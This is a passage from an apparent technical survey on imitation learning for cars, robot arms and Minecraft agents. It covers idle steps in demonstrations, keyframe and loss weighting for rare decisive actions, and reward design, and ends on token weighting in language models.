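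*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates both the mismatch and a remedy without reinforcement learning. The team adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to follow routes through cities, and tested it in closed loop on up to 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Among the variants they tried, longer offline imitation gave the lowest open-loop error of its family but added the most at-fault failures, meaning collisions the car caused or departures from the road. The evidence for harm is limited, because the difference in overall score was within the noise and the team made most such comparisons with a single training run.

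Gao and colleagues suggest that human recordings are a poor guide once the policy has strayed, because they show what someone did at another place and time. The team instead used a program with access to the map to calculate a way back from situations the policy had reached. Five rounds of closed-loop training raised the score from about 0.77 to 0.91 out of 1, and most of the gain depended on these corrections. A penalty for planning a path too close to obstacles or the road's edge raised the score by 0.11 when the policy was trained without corrections, but made no measurable difference when it was trained with them. Information about consequences therefore helped mainly when the training didn't specify the right path.

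Neither corrections nor penalties taught the car to brake for the vehicle ahead. Its training included no examples of when to slow down, and at-fault front collisions stayed at about 15. The car instead braked according to a hand-written rule that used openpilot's existing estimate of where the vehicle ahead was. Without the rule, front collisions rose to 76. As with the KAIROS agent's waterfall script, engineers programmed the decisive action instead of having the policy learn it.

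### Writing the reward

Learning from outcomes moves the difficulty from the demonstrations to the reward, since a policy will not learn what the reward leaves out. The score in Gao and colleagues' simulator did not account for traffic lights. When they had the car stop and wait exactly as the human driver had, its score did not improve, partly because replayed cars hit it from behind if it started late. Training a policy to maximize that score would give it no incentive to wait at a red light, although the recordings show people doing so.

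A reward that is correct but incomplete can also produce strange driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Engineers can add reward terms until the behavior looks right. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy by having it drive 1.6 billion simulated kilometers among copies of itself. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this training required nine individually tuned reward terms.

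The paper's own method used a simple reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second policy by reinforcement learning and penalized it for departing from the first in situations the second policy reached itself. In replayed human traffic, a policy trained on reward alone caused a collision in 2.1% of cases. Adding the human data reduced this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving. But the human data also raised the share of cases in which the car left the road, from 0.6% to 1.4%.

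In this experiment, the policy learned from the reward how to reach its goal without crashing, and it learned unwritten conventions from the demonstrations. *DriveDPO* similarly found that combining imitation with simulated outcomes worked better on NAVSIM than using either alone.

Making a beautiful waterfall is harder to reward. A program could check whether water has left the bucket, and rewarding that would probably teach an agent to pour. But the agent could earn the reward by emptying the bucket at its feet as soon as the episode began. People can judge the result, as the BASALT contractors did, but a choice between two recordings of average length gives at most one bit of information about some 3,400 steps and doesn't show which steps mattered. Engineers could instead reward the pour and leave the choice of ledge to imitation, much as Lu and colleagues rewarded safety and left the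 rest of driving to the recordings, but they would need to know already that pouring is the decisive action.

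## Does removing idle time from the demonstrations help?

Idle time is the most obvious filler in demonstrations, and engineers can delete it without deciding which of the other steps matter. If a policy starts acting after the idle steps are removed from its training data, those steps were partly why it wasn't acting before.

### Idle steps in Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent at OpenAI to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. The videos did not show which keys the players had pressed, so the team recorded about 2,000 hours of play by hired players and used it to train a second model to infer actions from video. The agent then learned from the inferred actions by behavioral cloning, at 20 steps a second.

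The most common human action was the *null action*, in which the player presses no key and leaves the mouse alone. It made up 35% of all steps. Players took it while waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions or getting a glass of water. Early clones often took it in more than 95% of steps.

The team compared four treatments of the data: keeping every null action, deleting all of them, deleting only runs of three or more, and deleting only runs of 21 or more (about a second). Deleting null actions generally helped and raised the agent's crafting rate for every item the team tracked. Deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters.

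Baker and colleagues give no reason for this, but the game's controls suggest one. Players gather all items of one kind into a single stack by double-clicking, which means pressing the attack button, releasing it and pressing it again. If the player does nothing else in between, the release is a null action, and deleting it turns the double-click into one long press. A filter that deletes only runs of three or more null actions keeps such short gaps. If it deletes only runs of 21 or more, it also keeps pauses of up to a second, which may teach the policy to stall. The ranking is uncertain because the team trained each version only once and earlier experiments had favored deleting every null action.

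Deleting null actions from the demonstrations did not always stop the agent from idling. One version produced many null actions, although its training data contained none, because its policy chose each key independently. Suppose that players always press exactly one of two keys, "forward" or "left", each half the time. A policy that learns both frequencies correctly but chooses each key independently will press neither in a quarter of steps. Baker and colleagues reduced the problem by having the policy choose most keys jointly.

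### One idle step can freeze a robot

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a similar failure in a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Its training data included BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations in which the first recorded action was always zero, meaning no movement. The trained policy frequently predicted zero and froze. Deleting the first step of every demonstration prevented this in most cases.

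A single step can do this much damage because a policy that stands still keeps receiving the same observation and is likely to output a zero action again, as with the stopped cars in CARLA.

The developers could not retrain RT-2-X, an older proprietary policy with the same problem, so they always ran its second most likely action, which greatly improved its performance. RT-2-X had therefore learned useful movements but often ranked them just below doing nothing, possibly because the demonstrated movements went in many directions, which divided their probability among many actions, while every idle step had the same label.

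### A robot arm that never started

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports the clearest test of removing idle time. An SO-101 robot arm, which costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and put it in a basket. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations, averaging 17 seconds each. Cowling set 25 aside and trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots. Cowling scored 1,340 episodes in total.

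In 282 of them, the arm never started. It followed its commands, but these kept it close to its starting position. The demonstrations typically had an idle stretch at the start because the operator waited before moving. Cowling removed these stretches from a copy of the data and retrained Diffusion Policy on that copy. The removed stretches had a median length of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames.

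| Policy | Never started | Successes with 12 demonstrations | With 50 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0 of 300 | 1 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 0 of 200 | 16 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 94 of 200 | 2 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | 106 of 110 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Diffusion Policy, lead-in removed | 15 of 150 | 0 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 12 of 30 |

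With the lead-in removed, nine of the 15 failures to start came from policies trained on only 12 demonstrations. Cowling tested the two versions on different days, so a change in the equipment could have produced the difference. To check, Cowling retrained a policy on the original data and tested it alongside the new ones. The retrained policy failed to start in nine of ten episodes.

Two results complicate this finding. First, two more policies trained on the original data, with a setting that averages the network's weights during training, failed to start in 8 of 20 episodes, compared with 27 of 30 for the original versions of the same policies. Two policies are too few to show whether the averaging helped or whether training runs vary that much anyway. Second, Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the original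 data started in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with 2 of 50 for the same policies in dim light. Unfamiliar lighting therefore contributed to the freezing, but removing the lead-in had a much larger effect.

Adding demonstrations did not reliably get the policies to start. Diffusion Policy trained on the original data failed to start in all 20 episodes with 12 demonstrations and in 18 of 20 with 200. SmolVLA failed to start in 22 of 40 and 19 of 40, respectively. The added demonstrations typically began with idle time too. When SmolVLA did start, more data raised its success rate from 11% to 71%. Idle time is a plausible cause of SmolVLA's failures to start as well, but Cowling did not test this by retraining it without the idle lead-in.

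ACT always started, and it succeeded more often with more data. It succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes with 12 demonstrations, 11 with 25, 18 with 50 and 37 with 100. With 12 demonstrations it usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50 it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 or more it seldom missed the ball or lost its grip. Its median time to start also rose from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds as the data grew, which suggests that it was copying some of the lead-in.

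It is unclear why only two of the policies froze. All four predict their actions in chunks, which *Diffusion Policy* (2023) argues makes a policy robust to pauses. In Cowling's experiment, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, less than the typical lead-in, so many of their training targets contained no movement. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, far enough to include the start of the movement. But π0.5 never froze, even though it predicted only about 1.7 seconds ahead. Cowling also trained a second version of π0.5, adjusting only 0.07% of the weights. It started moving in all 110 episodes but succeeded in only 4, so poor training alone does not explain freezing.

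The study covers one task, one arm and one operator, who also scored the episodes knowing which policy was running. Cowling checked the scores against the recordings and corrected 27 of them. Cowling trained every policy for the same number of updates, so each demonstration in a larger dataset was used less often. The success rates at 100 and 200 demonstrations may therefore understate the benefit of more data.

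### Prediction error missed the failure

In a follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well the same policies predicted the operator's actions in the 25 held-out demonstrations. Diffusion Policy trained on the original data had the lowest error of any policy, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 episodes. Its error was lower partly because the scoring compared fewer future steps for Diffusion Policy than for the others.

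SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. Once the arm had started, they also succeeded about equally often, in 71% and 73% of episodes. But SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all episodes, compared with 73% for π0.5, and nearly all of the difference came from episodes in which SmolVLA never started.

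Testing on recorded demonstrations cannot reveal that a policy will stay frozen, because the operator always moved eventually. The most similar frames are in the idle lead-in, where holding still is the correct prediction, so a frozen policy scores well on them. When Cowling compared matching Diffusion Policy models, removing the lead-in raised success from 2 of 40 episodes to 34 of 70, while prediction error got slightly worse. The errors are not strictly comparable because the two versions were scored on different frames, but they did not reflect the improvement in success.

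### Pauses before difficult movements

The lead-in was easy to delete because nothing in the task depended on it, but pauses in the middle of a task can be harder to remove. Chen, Brakel and colleagues found in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) that people controlling robot arms often slow down or pause just before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass or inserting a peg. Policies trained on these demonstrations tended to get stuck in the same places.

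Chen and colleagues trained policies on nine simulated two-arm tasks, with between 214 and 616 human demonstrations each. Among failed episodes, 84.9% contained idling. The researchers then deleted very small actions from the training data and had the policy carry out 40 steps between observations instead of 20. These changes cut that share to 3.5%, but often lowered the success rate, even after extensive tuning. The researchers suggest that the deleted actions included the small, careful movements that precision requires. The longer gap between observations could also have made the policy less precise, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

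They therefore left the pauses in the data and used them to detect trouble. When the arm has barely moved for a while, their method, Pause-Induced Perturbations, pushes it toward its starting position *s*₀. If the arm's joints are now at *s*ₜ, the new target is

$$a = \sigma s_t + (1-\sigma)s_0$$

With σ set to 0.6, as in the main simulations, the target is 40% of the way back. The policy then tries again from a slightly different position. Without retraining, this raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points across the nine tasks, and by almost 10 on a task of putting fruit in a bowl. Gains were smaller on insertion tasks, where objects often ended up far from any position in the demonstrations.

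The method helped more on a real robot hand that had to plug in a connector, where it raised success by 15 to 35 percentage points over 20 trials per connector. The hand's policy had learned from a million simulated episodes generated by another policy. These episodes contained no pauses, so deleting idle steps could not have helped, yet idling had occurred in 90% of the policy's failures. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to differences between the simulation and the real world and to details that the robot could not observe.

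Whether a mid-task pause is worth keeping depends on its cause. *MoMaGen* (2025), which also trains robots on simulated tasks, reports that operators hesitate before grasping because depth is hard to judge on a screen. A policy gains little from copying that hesitation. *MoMaGen* deletes a stretch of five steps only if no joint position changes by more than 0.001. This strict threshold should remove complete stops and keep most slow movements.

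### When holding still is the right action

Filtering out idle steps is now common. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), for example, removes near-zero actions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. But if engineers remove every idle step, the policy has no examples of when to wait.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot policies with an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. The arm should have stayed still, but it moved in all 200 episodes with every policy. Five of the policies completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Two policies tested on impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", also moved the arm every time.

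These results do not show that filtering caused the problem. Every demonstration also came with a task to perform, so the policies might have moved without instructions even if their data had included pauses. When Jang and colleagues added examples of holding still in response to empty or meaningless instructions, the policy stopped completing unrequested tasks when given such instructions. Its arm still often drifted by more than 5 centimeters, and it still acted on instructions that named objects missing from the scene. In some situations, doing nothing is the decisive action, as when a driver has to wait at a red light.

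### Which explanations the results favor

The position of the idle frames mattered more than their number. Removing the lead-in deleted 17.4% of the frames, which raised the share of every remaining frame by about a fifth. That change alone should have had a modest effect, but Diffusion Policy went from starting in 4% of episodes to starting in 90%. The idle frames all came at the start, where a policy that holds still keeps seeing much the same scene.

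Even at the start, how often the operator stayed still does not by itself explain such persistent freezing. A 2.8-second lead-in lasts 84 frames, and Diffusion Policy carried out 24 actions before choosing again. In 60 of those frames, the operator stayed still for at least the next 24 steps. If the frames all looked alike and the policy made each choice independently, holding still as often as the operator did, it would hold still 71% of the time. It would choose about 37 times in 30 seconds, so its chance of never moving would be less than one in 100,000.

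The policy's choices were probably far from independent, because its input hardly changed between them. Chen and colleagues found evidence for this in simulated tasks, where the policy's actions varied about a sixth as much when it was idling as when it was moving. This supports the broader form of the third explanation, the inertia that Codevilla and colleagues found in stopped cars. However, none of these experiments shows that the policies were copycats that relied on their previous action.

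The Minecraft agent also idled more than the frequency of idling in the demonstrations can explain. A policy that had learned the players' behavior perfectly, including when they stop and resume, would idle in 35% of steps on average, but the agent idled in 95%. If it was as likely as the players to stop at each active step, it must have been 35 times less likely to resume at each idle step. Such an error may barely raise the log loss. If the players' idle spells last five seconds on average and are equally likely to end at every step, the error adds only about 0.009 nats per step to the average loss. The first explanation is therefore right that an error with a tiny effect on the loss can ruin the policy's behavior, but the error is so damaging because of feedback from the policy's own inaction.

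The second explanation accounts for some of the freezing too. Brighter light helped Diffusion Policy start, and the robot hand idled even after training on data without pauses. But adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not help the robot arm start. The evidence for the fourth explanation is slight. Chen and colleagues also trained their policies to avoid actions that had led to idling in failed attempts, which raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points over learning only from successful attempts.

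Removing idle time would leave most of the imbalance in the waterfall agent's demonstrations. If 35% of the steps in an average MakeWaterfall episode were idle, deleting them would raise the pour's share of the data from 0.06% to 0.09%.

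## Can decisive steps be labeled and weighted in robots and cars?

Deleting idle steps barely raises the pour's share of the data, so engineers have also tried finding the decisive steps and giving them a larger *loss weight*, a number that sets how much each step counts in training. A *keyframe* is a step that a person or a program has marked as important, for instance because the action changes there. Choosing which steps to mark is the hard part, because demonstrations don't come with the decisive steps labeled.

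### Steps that past actions cannot predict

A copycat policy goes wrong where the demonstrator does something new, so its errors point to those moments. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Train a small network to predict each action from the actions before it, without any camera images.
2. Measure its squared error at every step of the demonstrations.
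3. Give more weight to the steps with large errors. In the driving experiments, the tenth of steps with the largest errors got a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1.
4. Train the policy itself, which does receive images, on the weighted loss.

The extra work took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset. With these weights, the marked steps, a tenth of all steps, carry 36% of the weight. Wen and colleagues argue that training favors a copycat whenever copying gives a lower error on the recordings than the policy that would drive best. Even the best driver has some error, because demonstrations are noisy and networks are imperfect. Extra weight on the steps where copying fails raises the copycat's error and can push it above the best driver's. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous.

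They tested the method in the CARLA simulator, on the NoCrash routes with dense traffic. In a second version of the test, they withheld the car's speed, so the policy had to infer it from past frames.

| Policy | Success, speed given | Success, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Past frames, equal weights | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past frames, keyframe weights | 43.4% | 36.8% |
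| Past frames, more weight on rare kinds of action | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Past frames, more weight on the policy's own errors | 3.0% | 10.0% |

Keyframe weighting was clearly the best method when the policy didn't receive the speed, but when it did, the weighting only raised its performance to the level of a policy that ignored the past.

The method in the fourth row, which corrects for rarity directly by giving rare actions more weight, did worse than equal weights. The researchers sorted actions into six groups, intended to match behaviors such as turning left or slowing down, and weighted each group inversely to its frequency. One likely reason this did worse is that a car halfway through a left turn is doing something rare but has already made its decision. The last row shows results for AdaBoost, a standard method that trains repeatedly and gives more weight to whatever the previous policy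 got wrong.

The team also trained three simulated robots from camera images. Keyframe weighting raised the average reward from 740 to 951 for Hopper, from 615 to 819 for HalfCheetah and from 614 to 769 for Walker2d. These results used weights that rose smoothly with the copycat's error. The simpler two-level weights lowered HalfCheetah's reward to 470, although those runs varied widely. When the robots received joint positions instead of images, the group's 2020 adversarial method did better than keyframe weighting on Hopper and HalfCheetah but worse on Walker2d.

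When the policy was given the speed, weighting the steps reduced its prediction error on held-out keyframes by 22% but raised its error on other steps by 27% and its overall error by 10%, even though the policy drove better.

With the speed withheld, the weighted policy had a 23% lower error than the unweighted one on the training data, even when every step counted equally. The unweighted policy had been trained to minimize exactly that error, so training had missed a better solution. This fits the third explanation, in which training stalls at copying, better than the first, because equal weights already favored the better policy.

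Wen and colleagues chose the weights by running policies and keeping the settings that earned the most reward, so the method used some information about outcomes. In CARLA, weights of 4 and 6 worked almost as well as 5, but with a much higher weight the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

### Keyframes in robot manipulation

Robot arms have simpler markers of decisive steps, since the gripper opens or closes and the arm stops. *Perceiver-Actor* (2022) used these markers to train PerAct, a policy that learns only keyframes. PerAct predicts where the arm should be at the next keyframe, and a motion planner works out the path. The loss excludes the steps in between.

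Papers describe the keyframe rule differently. *Perceiver-Actor* defines a keyframe as a step at which the joints are nearly still and the gripper state has not changed. *PerAct2* (2024), which extends the method to two arms, marks a step if a gripper state changes or an arm stops. *ROSA* (2025) requires both stillness and a gripper change in its text, but its pseudocode accepts either. Accepting either condition captures the most events, including the hesitations before difficult grasps that Chen and colleagues found in human demonstrations.

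*AffordanceVLA* (2026) uses six rules, one of which marks the frame 30 frames before each gripper change, when the arm is facing its target but has not touched it. Marking the moment the gripper closes would be too late, because the robot has already chosen where to grasp.

*Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) chooses waypoints without using grippers or stops as cues. Its program looks for the smallest set of points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduces the recorded path within a chosen error. A long, straight reach needs only its endpoints, while an intricate movement needs many points. The paper reports gains in success of up to 25% in simulation and 4% to 28% on a real two-armed robot. But the shape of a path doesn't show which parts mattered, so a pointless detour gets waypoints too.

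Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Keypose or Dense?*, tested when it helps to learn endpoints instead of every step. A scripted expert stacked one cube on another in six stages. One policy learned the expert's command at every step, and the other learned the position where the current stage ends. With 100 clean demonstrations, the endpoint policy scored 83.6% and the every-step policy 79.7%. With 250, the endpoint policy scored 89.2% and the every-step policy 93.7%. With 500 or more, the two were about equal.

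The researchers then slowed the demonstrations down and added pauses and detours. The step-by-step policy's success rate fell from 80% to 48%, while the endpoint policy's stayed above 78% at every level of disturbance. Some of the drop came from slowness, since the step-by-step policy apparently copied the delays and ran out of time. In a separate set of scenes with the most disturbed demonstrations, doubling the time limit raised the step-by-step policy's success rate from 46% to 71%, still below the endpoint policy's 89%.

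The result reversed on a real robot. After training on 90 human demonstrations of opening a drawer, the step-by-step policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the endpoint policy in 2. The gripper had to turn about 90 degrees to grasp the handle. People did most of the turning in the last few centimeters, but the endpoint policy's controller finished the turn much earlier, which probably put the arm in positions that no demonstration covered. When Ge and colleagues adjusted the controller to turn and advance more like people did, the policy succeeded in 11 trials.

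A similar failure occurred in a simulated task of standing a peg upright. The endpoint policy predicted the right endpoints, but the gripper came down before the wrist had finished turning and jammed on the peg, so the policy succeeded in only 1% of episodes, compared with 77% for the step-by-step policy. Success in these tasks depended on the movement between keyframes, even though that movement looks unimportant.

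### Braking and starting at traffic lights

A recorded drive shows when the driver braked or pulled away, so a program can mark those moments without human labels. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used these marks to weight the training of a driving policy at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The policy predicts the car's path over the next five seconds from camera images, past motion and the route. In the team's data, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest about 2.8%.

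For each frame, the program looks at the path the driver went on to take and checks it for six events, which the paper calls triggers:

| Braking triggers | Acceleration triggers |
|---|---|
| Slows by more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second | Starts from rest and keeps accelerating |
| Slows by more than 3 m/s² in any tenth of a second | Accelerates by more than 2.5 m/s² at any step |
| Is moving and then loses more than 30% of its speed | Gains more than 2 m/s |

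Each trigger has a fixed weight, which is larger for rarer events. The program takes the largest braking weight and the largest acceleration weight that apply to a frame, multiplies them and caps the result at 15. Frames without any trigger get a weight of 1. The last step rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the *N* frames in a training batch:

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

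Suppose every hard-braking frame had the maximum weight of 15 and every other frame had a weight of 1. The average would be 1.21, so the rescaled weights would be 12.4 and 0.83. Hard braking would then make up 19% of the total weight instead of 1.5%, and every other frame would count 17% less.

Without rescaling, the whole loss would grow. Sudhakar and colleagues warn that this acts like a larger learning rate and upsets the balance with the other parts of the training loss. Adam-type optimizers, which the team used, cancel much of the learning-rate effect but don't correct the imbalance.

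One of those other parts is *auxiliary* training, which teaches the network to output the color of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. The labels come from the car's existing perception software. The table shows the two methods separately. Overshoot means the predicted path crosses the stop line at a red light, but the driver stayed behind it. A false stop means the predicted speed drops below 1 m/s at a green light, but the driver kept going.

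| Training | Error over 3 s at lights | Error over 3 s elsewhere | Red-light overshoot | False stops at green | Speed error at stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.274 m | 0.268 m | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s |
| Weighting only | 0.264 m | 0.259 m | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Auxiliary only | 0.255 m | 0.252 m | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s |
| Both | 0.247 m | 0.241 m | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s |

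Weighting alone reduced the distance between the predicted and actual paths by about 4%, both at lights and elsewhere. Nobody measured whether it made the policy more likely to stop at a red light. The full system overshot less often than the baseline, but auxiliary training alone achieved the same reduction. Adding the weights mainly improved the speed at the stop line. The full system also wrongly stopped at green lights more often than the baseline. The weights are unlikely to be the main cause, because auxiliary training alone had the highest rate.

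These differences are small, and the paper gives no uncertainty for them. The predicted paths also never controlled a car, so the test could not reveal a policy that brakes and then stays stopped. However, at traffic lights, the full system reduced five-second prediction error by 12% in frames where the driver was about to slow down and by 6% where the driver was about to speed up.

### Why equal weights for each behavior are not enough

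Another approach is to sort the demonstrations into behaviors and give each behavior the same total weight. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) explain in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* how this helps. If training ends at an average loss of *L*, measured as the excess over the lowest possible value, a behavior that makes up a fraction ρ of the data can have a loss as high as *L*/ρ. A behavior that supplies a seventh of the data could therefore have a loss seven times the average. With three equally weighted behaviors, none can have a loss more than three times the average.

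Parekh and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. When one position had 9 demonstrations and the other two had 27 each, the arm succeeded significantly less often at that position than when each had 21. Repeating the nine demonstrations until all positions counted equally made up for the shortage on the left and in the middle, but not on the right, where a switch often blocked the arm's way. They attribute this to overfitting, because the harder position needed more varied examples but got repeats of the same nine.

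Equal weights also don't account for how much precision a behavior needs. Parekh and colleagues compare throwing a ball at a moving target with dropping it into a large bin. With equal weights, the robot will probably still learn the throw less well because it is harder. Even if it reached the same loss on both, it would miss the target more often than the bin.

Re-Mix, an earlier method, tries to allow for difficulty by giving more weight to behaviors whose loss is far above that of a reference policy trained on the original data. This worked fairly well when all the demonstrations were good. But when Parekh and colleagues mixed 60 good demonstrations with 30 poor ones, Re-Mix raised the poor ones' share of the weight from 33% to 53%. According to the team, the reference policy had already learned the more common good demonstrations, so the remaining room for improvement was in the poor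 ones.

The paper's own method first estimates the lowest loss the policy could reach on each behavior with the data mixture that best suits that behavior. It then sets the weights so that the loss on every behavior is equally far above its estimated minimum. This cut the poor demonstrations' share to 6%. In the block task, the resulting policy did significantly better than Re-Mix's at two of the three positions. In a second task, with a drawer and a sliding door, the methods did not differ significantly.

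The learned weights still did not match weights chosen by hand. Parekh and colleagues explain that a method without access to test runs can measure only open-loop error.

### Weighting the pour itself

The doctoral thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes Voggite, its author's 2022 BASALT entry, which weighted each action inversely to its frequency. That year's cloned baseline, which started from OpenAI's VPT agent, failed differently from the 2021 agent. It did empty its bucket, but tended to do so in random places and then wander on.

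Ishida blames missing information. The agent's memory covered only 6.4 seconds, and a close-up view of a hillside doesn't show whether the agent should be climbing up to pour or coming down to take the picture. Whether the bucket is full or empty does show this, but the bucket is a small detail on the screen. A larger weight on pouring might help the network detect the bucket, but it cannot restore information that is no longer in the agent's memory.

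After the agent used the bucket, Voggite's script turned the agent around, moved it backward for five seconds and ended the episode. The learned policy therefore had to find a place and pour, but did not have to remember that it had poured.

The other tasks help a little to separate the effect of the weights from that of the script. In the cave task, the agent had to find a cave and press Escape inside it, another rare, decisive action. Voggite had no script for this task, but in the ratings that Milani and colleagues published, it beat the baseline by 0.64, close to its 0.66 lead on the waterfall task. On the animal pen task, Voggite had both the weights and a script that made it place more blocks, but it rated no higher than the baseline. Ishida had also changed the training in other ways, such as shuffling the examples, and did not report a test of the weights alone.

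### Signals closer to the consequences

A program can also mark a step by what the action changed. In a 2021 contest to mine a diamond in Minecraft, one team weighted each step by how much the game's data changed, including what the player carried and held. This would pick out the pour, because a full bucket becomes an empty one. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) reports that the entry scored 22.97, compared with 12.79 for the previous year's entry it was based on, though the team had also made three other changes.

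*Grana* (2026) weights steps in robot demonstrations by measured progress through the task. Steps with high progress get full weight, those in the middle get half, and the rest get zero. In a task with nine subtasks, a step in a human demonstration gets full weight if the robot is progressing fast enough to finish within about 86 seconds. A pause still gets half weight, because only steps that undo progress fall below the lower threshold. These weights provide some of the information about outcomes that is needed, according to the fourth explanation, but someone has to define progress first.

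Other recent systems use signals that are easier to obtain. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) bases its weights on the gap between a robot's commanded and actual positions, which can appear when the arm presses against something. *AttenA+* (2026) treats some actions as more important than others based on the arm's speed. *Apprentice* (2026) trains game agents on a program's advice, which is mostly to wait, and combines a weight for timing with one for how critical the step is.

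*Reading Geometric Anchors* (2026) gives more weight to stages of a demonstration where the policy's error has been high, much as AdaBoost did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But it averages the error over whole stages and keeps the weights between 0.6 and 3 before rescaling, so a few odd steps cannot dominate training.

Each signal marks some steps that don't matter and misses some that do:

| What marks a step | Used by | Can wrongly mark | Can miss |
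|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions fail to predict it | Wen and colleagues | Twitches and recording errors | A decision to carry on as before |
| Gripper changes or arm stops | *PerAct2* | Hesitation | A push made without stopping |
| Speed changes | Sudhakar and colleagues | Routine slowing for a bend | Swerving at constant speed |
| Action is rare | Ishida | A rare action with no effect | A common click at the decisive moment |
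| Inventory changes | *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* | Picking up dirt | The choice of a good ledge |
| Progress is high | *Grana* | Steps that merely coincide with progress | A step whose effect appears later |

The omission in the first row matters in traffic. If the light turns green while a pedestrian is still crossing, the driver decides to keep braking. A detector that looks for changes in action misses this decision because the action stays the same.

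### What weighting costs

False alarms dilute the effect of weighting. Suppose a detector marks 120 steps in a 1,200-step episode and gives each a weight of 5, but only one of them is the pour. The pour's share of the total weight rises from 0.08% to 0.30%, while the other 119 marked steps share 35%. In Minecraft, many of those would be sudden mouse movements. Wen and colleagues also warn that recording errors would get high weights, because past actions cannot predict them.

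The earlier example of a hundredfold weight on pouring showed that weights can also distort the policy's probabilities. In general, if the expert takes action *a* with probability *q*(*a*) in some situation, and the action has a weight of *w*(*a*), the policy with the lowest weighted log loss gives it the probability

$$p(a) = \frac{w(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_b w(b)\,q(b)}$$

Suppose a policy's input does not show the traffic light, and drivers at rest start moving in 1% of steps. Giving those starts a weight of 5 raises the policy's probability of starting at each step from 1% to 4.8%, so its average wait falls from 100 steps to 21 and it often drives off while the light is still red. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 does not change this, because it multiplies them all by the same number. If the input does show the light and drivers always start when it turns green, the weight does not cause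 early starts.

Inverse-frequency weights can distort a policy's action probabilities much more. Players in the waterfall task right-clicked in roughly one step in 56, so clicking would get about 55 times the weight of not clicking. In situations where players click 1% of the time, the policy with the lowest weighted loss clicks 36% of the time. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, an engineer who knows the weights can recover the original frequencies by dividing each action's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

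Heavy weights also make training noisier, because fewer examples determine each update. Statisticians estimate a weighted batch's effective size, the number of equally weighted examples it is equivalent to, by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Wen and colleagues' weights reduce a batch's effective size to 58% of its actual size. If 1.5% of frames have a weight of 15 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective size is about a third of the actual size.

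If the pour is a single step in 1,200, it would need a weight of about 1,200 to supply half of the total weight. In batches of 120 randomly chosen steps, about nine updates in ten would then contain no pour, and in the tenth it would make up 91% of the weight. Larger batches smooth this out, but eighty demonstrations still contain only about 80 pours, whatever the weight. A network that trains hard enough on them may memorize the 80 ledges.

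## Can decisive steps be found in language model training?

Nothing in a text marks the tokens that mattered, whereas a recorded drive shows when the driver braked. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists as a limitation of pretraining that the objective "weights every token equally" and takes no account of which ones it matters most to get right. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) similarly notes that training on likelihood makes "no distinction between important errors", such as made-up facts, and unimportant ones, such as picking one synonym over another.

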